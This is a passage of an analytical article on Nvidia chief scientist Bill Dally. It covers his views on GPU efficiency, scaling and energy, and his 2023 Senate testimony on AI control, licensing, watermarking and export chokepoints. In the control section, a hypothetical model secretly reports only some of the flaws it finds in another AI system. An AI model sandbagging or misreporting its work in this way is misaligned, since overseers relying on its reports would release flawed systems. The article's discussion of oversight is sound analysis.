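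The fine scales help. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training* describes an Nvidia test in which a model trained in MXFP4, a rival format with coarser scales, needed 36 percent more data to match one trained in NVFP4. Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell, has a peak speed three times as high at 4 bits as at 8, but the reported gain in training speed is smaller. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs trained a 405-billion-parameter model 1.9 times as fast at 4 bits as 512 ordinary Blackwells did at 8, and part of that gain may come from the newer chip.

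### Below four bits

The moderator in Singapore asked what comes after 4 bits. Dally said chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits", but he couldn't discuss some of the methods because they will be in upcoming GPUs. He doesn't think one bit is the limit either, since arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a symbol in less than one bit on average.

Compression of this kind reduces what a chip has to store and move. It doesn't obviously reduce the work of arithmetic, because the chip has to decode the numbers before multiplying them. The scales also take up a larger share of the storage. If every 16 numbers still share an 8-bit scale, going from 4 bits to 2 reduces the real size from 4.5 bits per number to 2.5, a factor of 1.8. The 3-bit results from 2021 suggest that weights can shrink further than activations. BERT-large lost only 1.4 points with 3-bit weights and 8-bit activations,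 while ResNet50 lost 6.4 with both at 3 bits.

Complex instructions, the other large factor in Dally's account of past gains, offer even less room for improvement. He puts the overhead of instructions on current GPUs at about 11 percent, so removing all of it would make little difference. He said in Singapore that "some of the easy things have been mined", though he still sees "room for a bunch of doublings".

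### Thousands of GPUs at once

The computation needed to train a leading model grew by a factor of about 10 million between AlexNet in 2012 and the largest models of 2024. Dally credits a factor of 5,000 to faster GPUs and the remaining factor of 2,000 to using more of them.

This split overstates the individual GPU's contribution. The factor of 5,000 is a ratio of peak inference speeds and includes gains from 4-bit numbers and sparsity, which developers weren't generally using to train models in 2024. An H100 doing dense 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, is about 250 times as fast as the K20X. On that basis, larger clusters and longer training runs account for a factor of about 40,000.

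Dally describes several ways to divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the groups exchange their updates after every batch. When the model is too big for one GPU, engineers can also cut its matrices into slices (tensor parallelism) or give different layers to different GPUs (pipeline parallelism). In his 2023 slides, he estimates that one copy of GPT-4's parameters fills 20 GPUs.

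All of these methods need fast networks. Nvidia's NVL72 cabinet connects 72 Blackwell GPUs with copper cables at 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. The GPUs sit close together because an electrical signal at 200 gigabits per second fades quickly with distance. Ethernet or InfiniBand networks link the cabinets into clusters of tens of thousands, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, of GPUs, at roughly a tenth of that bandwidth or less. To reduce the traffic, Nvidia's switches add up the GPUs' updates and send back the sums, which halves the data the GPUs must exchange.

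For inference, Dally worries more about delay. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPUs have to read all the weights involved. AI agents and reasoning models make the wait longer because they write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Blackwell systems reach about 250 tokens per second for a single user, and in Singapore Dally said he hoped to reach 2,500 to 5,000. Two months earlier, in a conversation with Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean at Nvidia's GTC conference, he had talked about 10,000 to 20,000 for relatively big models, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026).

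At 10,000 tokens per second, there are 100 microseconds to generate each token. A B200's memory can deliver 0.8 gigabytes in that time, so a model that reads 80 gigabytes of weights per token would need at least 100 GPUs. They would have to exchange results many times within the 100 microseconds. Dally wants routers that add less than 50 nanoseconds each, a third of what his Torus Routing Chip added in the 1980s. Nvidia is experimenting with links that run at 200 gigabits per second instead of 400, because slower signals don't need the error correction that causes much of the delay.

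### Electricity

Training computation grew 10-million-fold, while GPU efficiency improved 1,250-fold by the figures on Dally's 2024 slides. At those rates, the energy for a leading training run rose about 8,000-fold, and by more if real efficiency gains were smaller. His 2023 slides list an eight-GPU H100 server at 11.3 kilowatts, half of it for the GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in such servers would draw about 140 megawatts before cooling, seven times what DARPA's study group allowed for its exaflop computer.

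Dally's advice for saving energy is "Don't move the data." He told Dean that an NVFP4 multiply-add uses about 10 femtojoules (0.01 pJ), and that fetching the data from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much. Most of the energy used to read DRAM goes into moving bits to the GPU, so Nvidia is exploring stacking DRAM directly on top of it. Dally expects this to give ten times the bandwidth with less energy per bit, which he said "winds up being the same power, but with way more performance".

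Analog and in-memory computing are more radical approaches to the same problem. An analog chip represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, and an in-memory design calculates inside the memory array so that the weights never move. Dally has given both little attention. Analog appears in his 2023 slides as one way to represent a number, but not in his comparison of errors or his list of future directions. Stacked memory also shortens the distance data travels, while keeping the arithmetic digital and the GPU programmable.

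In his written testimony to the US Senate, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) conceded that training uses significant energy but claimed that "once trained, running AI models saves energy". His example was AI simulation of weather, climate and fluid flow, which he said is up to 100,000 times more efficient than conventional simulation. This supports his claim for models that replace a heavier calculation, but a chatbot usually doesn't replace one. More efficient simulation can also lead people to run many more simulations.

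Dally's later statements are hard to reconcile with the general claim. His 2024 slides describe the energy demands of deep learning as "growing rapidly" and only partly offset by efficiency, and list wider deployment and longer reasoning during inference among the causes. At the London panel in November 2025, he said models were getting more efficient, with newer forms of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the others) giving equal or better results for far less computation. He argued that this makes new uses affordable and so increases demand. He said the world had reached "maybe one percent of the ultimate demand", according to The Singju Post's transcript, and that he saw no bubble. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and his employer, Nvidia, would supply the hardware for the remaining demand.

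Taken literally, it implies a hundredfold increase in use. In 2024 Dally forecast a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a gain of 10 to 100 times from better and more specialised models. Together these would cover a hundredfold increase in use only if the work per request stopped growing, and he expects agents and reasoning to increase that work.

### Chips designed with AI

Dally's best-documented example of AI in chip design is NVCell. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits that engineers combine to make a chip. This used to take eight people about ten months. NVCell, a program based on reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), now does the work, and Dally told Dean that the results are better than human designs. ChipNeMo, a language model trained on Nvidia's internal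 documents, answers junior engineers' questions and summarises bug reports. Dally gave no figure for the time it saves.

Eight people working for ten months is less than seven person-years, and Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000. NVCell therefore saves about 0.2 percent of that effort, although it may save more calendar time if other work has to wait for the cells. Dally told Dean he would "love to simply say, 'Design me a new GPU,'" and go skiing until it was done, but he thought that was a long way off. By July 2026 Nvidia was using AI more widely in chip engineering. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) quotes Tim Costa, an Nvidia vice president, describing AI as becoming "foundational engineering infrastructure". The article gives only one speed measurement, a 1.5-fold gain in chip-design software, and that gain came from a new Nvidia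 CPU rather than from AI.

### The pace ahead

Merritt reports in *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote* that in 2020 Dally called Huang's law, with its yearly doubling, "the metric that matters". He was more cautious in Singapore, when an audience member doubted that smaller numbers could deliver another 10-million-fold gain in ten years. Dally answered that the 5,000-fold gain per GPU was "really 2,500", because the latest GPU is two dies, and that "if we can keep doubling our performance every GPU generation, we'll still get there".

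Nvidia's main generations have recently come about two years apart, so doubling GPU performance with each one would give only a 32-fold gain in a decade. Another 10-million-fold increase would then require about 300,000 times as many GPUs. Even if performance doubled every year, it would take 10,000 times as many, or a billion GPUs for a developer that now uses 100,000. Faster chips and larger clusters alone almost certainly can't repeat the last decade's growth.

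The next generation, at least, looks better than Dally's cautious forecast. Nvidia rates Rubin, Blackwell's successor, at 5 times Blackwell's speed for 4-bit inference and 3.5 times for 4-bit training. Doubling every year for two years would make it 4 times as fast. These are peak speeds, but Nvidia reached them without reducing the number of bits again.

Better models are the other source of progress, and Dally expects more of them. In Singapore he recalled that GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, beat its predecessor with about a tenth of the operations. He can't predict the next such design, so he wants GPUs to stay programmable. He warned that a chip built too closely around one kind of attention could not have adapted to DeepSeek's V3 model.

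The price of a given result can fall faster than peak speed rises, because models improve too. Peak speed is the most one chip could do, while the price also depends on how many operations the model needs, how well the software uses the chip and what AI companies charge.

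## What Dally says about AI risk and regulation

Dally made his fullest public statement on AI risk on 12 September 2023, when he testified under oath for Nvidia before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had recently published a framework for an AI law. They wanted licences for companies that develop high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, liability for harm and limits on exports. The other witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

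*Testimony of Bill Dally* (Dally, 2023) sets out Nvidia's position in writing. Dally read a shorter version aloud, and *Transcript* (Miller, 2023) contains that version and the questioning that followed. The two versions differ in a few places, and Dally usually concedes less in the spoken one.

### Control

Dally's argument starts from what a model is, a program that takes an input and produces an output. Developers choose a task and train the model to do it, and people then decide what to connect the output to. A model trained to answer questions may be able to explain how to fly an aircraft, but it can't take one over, because nobody has connected it to one. He concluded that people will always decide how much power to give AI, and that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do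 any intellectual task a person can.)

Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally said he had meant AI that gets out of control, not autonomous AI, which people already use in autonomous vehicles. He wanted a human between a model's output and any grievous harm it could cause. He said this would keep AI from shutting down the power grid or making airplanes fall out of the sky. His own example fits this rule badly, because a fully driverless car can kill someone and has no human between the model's output and the brakes.

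Smith also wanted the worst fears to remain science fiction, but he thought this would take work. He asked for safety brakes on any AI that controls critical infrastructure, like the circuit breaker in a house. Dally saw human control as a result of the way software works, whereas Smith treated it as a requirement that a company could fail to meet.

In his written statement, Dally also warned that frontier models, meaning next-generation models far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". He said developers should therefore not release them until they are safe and do exactly what people want. This warning is hard to reconcile with his confidence. He left it out when he spoke, and went straight from mentioning frontier models to dismissing the fear of losing control of them.

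The warning and the argument are only partly compatible. Dally relied on two limits: what a model can do and what it can reach. The warning undermines the first, because a model with skills that nobody expected doesn't "do only what we train it to do", to use Dally's phrase from the same document. The second still holds, since even a very capable model can't operate a machine it has no path to. But people have to judge which connections are safe, and they will judge badly if they don't know what the model can do. Internet access, for instance, gives far more power to a model that can break into computers than to one that can't.

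The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Senator Jon Ossoff asked about models that could help a relatively unskilled person make biological weapons. In that case, the human between the model's output and the harm is the source of the danger.

Since the hearing, people have connected AI agents to their accounts, and the agents can now use them to browse the web, send email and make purchases. Dally could reply that people granted those connections and can withdraw them. That is a good answer to the worry that agents have seized power. It does less to show that a human stays in the loop, because much of an agent's value comes from users not having to approve every step. It also leaves the claim that people "will always decide" weak, since they can decide to give away almost all their control.

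Limits on connections also don't help against a model that does its assigned work badly without disclosing it. Suppose a company uses a model to look for dangerous flaws in another AI system, and the model reports only some of the flaws it finds. The report may look thorough, so the company may release the system with the other flaws still in it.

Such a model wouldn't have escaped or taken control of anything, so the case wouldn't refute Dally's statement about uncontrollable AGI. But it would be a problem for his safeguard, because a person checking a model's output can prevent harm only by recognising bad output. Here that would mean knowing how much better the model could have done. The case fits his written warning about frontier models much better than it fits his claim that a model does only what people train it to do.

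Huang has been more willing than Dally to discuss what should happen if control fails. He still calls AI "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). But he has also suggested rules that would be pointless if no lab could ever lose control. He has said that labs shouldn't ship models they can't control (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*) and that unsafe experiments would be a reason to shut labs down (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*).

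### Human-level AI

At the London panel in November 2025, the moderator asked how many years it would take for machines to match human intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected a machine that always wins a debate with a person "within twenty years". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, saw no conceptual reason why machines couldn't eventually do almost everything people can. He noted that the length of the tasks AI can plan had grown exponentially for six years. If that continued, AI would reach an employee's level in about five more, though only for one category of engineering tasks. He stressed the uncertainty and said people should plan for it. (The Singju Post's transcript gives this answer to Yann LeCun, but Pace, in *Artificial intelligence as human, experts*, attributes its opening to Bengio.)

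Dally agreed with Huang that it was "the wrong question". He said Nvidia's goal is to augment people, not to replace or surpass them. AI can recognise 22,000 categories of object or solve olympiad mathematics problems, which leaves people free to be creative and empathetic and to deal with each other. He wasn't sure AI would ever do those things.

This answer is about aims, while Hinton and Bengio were making predictions. Nvidia's aims don't determine what its customers will build, and some AI companies do intend to surpass people. If Hinton is right, the human in the loop, Dally's own safeguard, will eventually be checking the work of a machine that can win any argument about whether the work is sound. Earlier on the panel, Bengio said he had changed his whole research agenda after ChatGPT came out, because people might build machines that have goals without controlling those goals. That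 worry challenges Dally's 2023 argument, which assumes that developers choose what a model is for and that training makes it do that.

Four months after the panel, in his conversation with Google's Jeff Dean, Dally seemed to expect more of AI. He hoped to hand it the design of a whole GPU, and he thought a master agent would direct specialised agents that negotiate with one another, much as engineers do in meetings. That would seem to require some creativity. He also asked Dean how close the industry was to a model that can train its own successor, which Bengio had said could change the situation. Dean said it was "not quite there yet". Computer Weekly's account of the conversation contains nothing from Dally on risk or regulation, and he has said little publicly about either since 2023. He may have said more as a government adviser, since Applied Materials lists him as a member of the President's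 Council of Advisors on Science and Technology since 2021.

### Licences for uses

Dally recommended regulating uses of AI, which makes sense if the danger lies in what people connect a model to. He pointed out that much of the law already applies. A medical chatbot has to meet the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration, and a bank that uses AI to decide on loans has to follow lending law. Blumenthal had answered this point in his opening remarks, saying that general consumer law doesn't remove the need for specific rules on car safety or medical devices.

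In writing, Dally recommended going further than existing law, saying that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". When he spoke, he said they "could be subject to enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary", which leaves open whether any new licences are needed. None of the senators asked him about the difference.

Ossoff asked how Congress should define what needs a licence. Dally said it depends on the application, because a model that chooses a medical procedure can do serious harm, while one that controls the temperature of a building might waste some power. This answer is closer to his written version. It works well for products with one purpose, but is less helpful for a general model such as ChatGPT, which may give medical advice in one conversation and write a poem in the next.

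Smith's proposal covered such models. He wanted the most advanced ones to require a licence before release, just as the US aviation authority certifies a new Boeing before an airline can fly it. Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when they begin and end a training run. Dally's warning about hidden capabilities is a reason to prefer Smith's approach, because a dangerous capability can exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

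For frontier models, however, Dally proposed only cooperation between government and industry, starting with the White House's voluntary commitments, which include testing before deployment. Nvidia endorsed the commitments on the day of the hearing. In *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Finkle reports that Dally suggested that making sure very large models are safe is "a natural role for regulators". That suggestion is firmer than anything in his written or spoken statement.

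Dally thought governments could regulate the deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation. He said the parameters of even a very large model fit on a large USB drive, and people can train one in a data centre anywhere. The claim about the drive is consistent with his estimate that GPT-4's parameters fill 20 GPUs, which is 1.6 terabytes at 80 gigabytes each. He argued that if American rules were too strict, the best people would go to another country to build their models.

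But portable models also make deployment hard to regulate. Ossoff noted that someone could load a trained model onto an offline device. Hartzog agreed that there are limits to what anyone could know about such uses, and he feared the surveillance that a serious attempt would involve. Dally's approach suits hospitals, banks and airlines, which regulators already supervise. When use is secret, training may be easier to monitor than deployment, at least for the largest models, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs drawing some 140 megawatts is difficult to hide. Dally's concern about researchers moving abroad is the better argument against strict rules on creating models, although it is weaker if other countries adopt similar rules.

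Hartzog objected to starting with deployment. He said that no technology is neutral and that facial recognition, for example, gives power to whoever is watching. He argued that lawmakers should regulate how companies design AI systems and prohibit some practices, including emotion recognition and social scoring. Dally had just told the lawmakers that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Hartzog urged them to resist the idea that AI is inevitable.

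### Labels instead of bans

Several senators were worried about the 2024 elections, and Amy Klobuchar, Hawley and two colleagues had just introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates. Dally called such content a grave concern but opposed a ban and preferred disclosure. He said AI-generated content is speech and banning it would set a dangerous precedent.

Dally proposed that cameras and audio recorders sign each genuine recording, so that people could check where it came from, and that AI-generated material carry a watermark or other label. He told Senator John Kennedy that people should in most cases have a right to know when AI has made something. Asked whether they should also have a right to know who owns the AI, he said he would probably want to know but wasn't sure disclosure should be required.

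Labels work best when the person who made the content is willing to use them. Klobuchar had described a scam in which someone used a fake version of a young Marine's voice to phone his family and ask for money. A criminal won't add a watermark, and a family won't find a missing signature suspicious until most genuine calls carry one. Dally partly allowed for this by also calling for public education.

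Smith was also uneasy about removing political content and leaned towards relabelling altered videos, though he saw no reason to extend free-speech protection to the Russian government. Blumenthal doubted that corrections would arrive in time, because a campaign can change within minutes or hours. Hartzog supported firm prohibitions on deceptive election ads and considered disclosure alone a half measure, because it leaves in place the advertising business that makes spreading lies profitable.

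### Chokepoints

Dally told the senators that no nation, "and certainly no company", has a chokepoint, a supply it controls and could use to restrict AI development elsewhere. He said American chips might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but developers abroad had other viable choices. He concluded that safe AI needs international rules. In writing, he added that the rules won't be effective unless every major power takes part, but he left this out when he spoke.

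Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology. The United States cooperates with rivals on nuclear safety but restricts the sale of key equipment to them. The Biden administration had begun to do something similar with AI in October 2022, when it blocked sales to China of some advanced chips and of the equipment for making them.

Dally rejected the comparison. He said that buyers who couldn't get chips from American companies would get them elsewhere, and that the damage would go beyond lost sales because chips need software to be useful. If the standard AI chip came from Singapore, he said, engineers everywhere would start writing their software for it, it would become the dominant chip, and the United States would lose its lead.

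The point about software weakens his claim that there is no chokepoint. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2006, and Dally's written statement lists more than 300 software libraries and 4 million developers. A buyer who loses access to Nvidia's chips loses much of that too, and can't replace it quickly. So for some years, the United States probably does hold something close to a chokepoint. Dally's Singapore example is better read as a warning that using it would give other countries more reason to build a substitute.

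Another possible chokepoint is further up the supply chain. After the hearing, Hawley asked in writing what would happen to Nvidia's supplies if Taiwan were invaded. Dally replied in one sentence in *Questions for the Record* that Nvidia would need other sources for "a wide range of components and services". He didn't name any of those sources or estimate how long switching to them would take.

Smith accepted that other suppliers might step in, but said a company should know how it wants its technology used. If it loses sales by refusing to help someone abuse people's rights, he said, "that's the best reason in the world to lose some business". Hartzog added that the United States shouldn't want to win a race to violate human rights. Dally had earlier expressed a partly similar view, telling Senator Marsha Blackburn that Nvidia needs to be very careful about whom it sells to.

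Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. Export limits reduce its sales directly, and limits on creating models would reduce demand for the chips that train them. Licences for medical or financial services would mainly affect other companies. Dally accepted the rules that would cost Nvidia least and argued against those that would cost it most. In his written answers to Hawley, he also asked for policies that keep world markets open to American firms. His arguments may still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to check them against what has happened since.

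In October 2026 Huang said he would stop supplying any customer that was building unsafe AI, though Nvidia would talk to the company first, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). The threat would be empty if the customer could buy equally good chips from someone else. This is only Huang's view of his own company's importance, but it is hard to reconcile with Dally's earlier claim that no company controls a chokepoint.

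Dally's warning about software has held up better. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and each developer that writes software for those chips makes them more useful to the next one. Dally described the same process in 2023, using Singapore as the example instead of China. However, running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and one Chinese company's choice doesn't show that developers elsewhere are leaving Nvidia.
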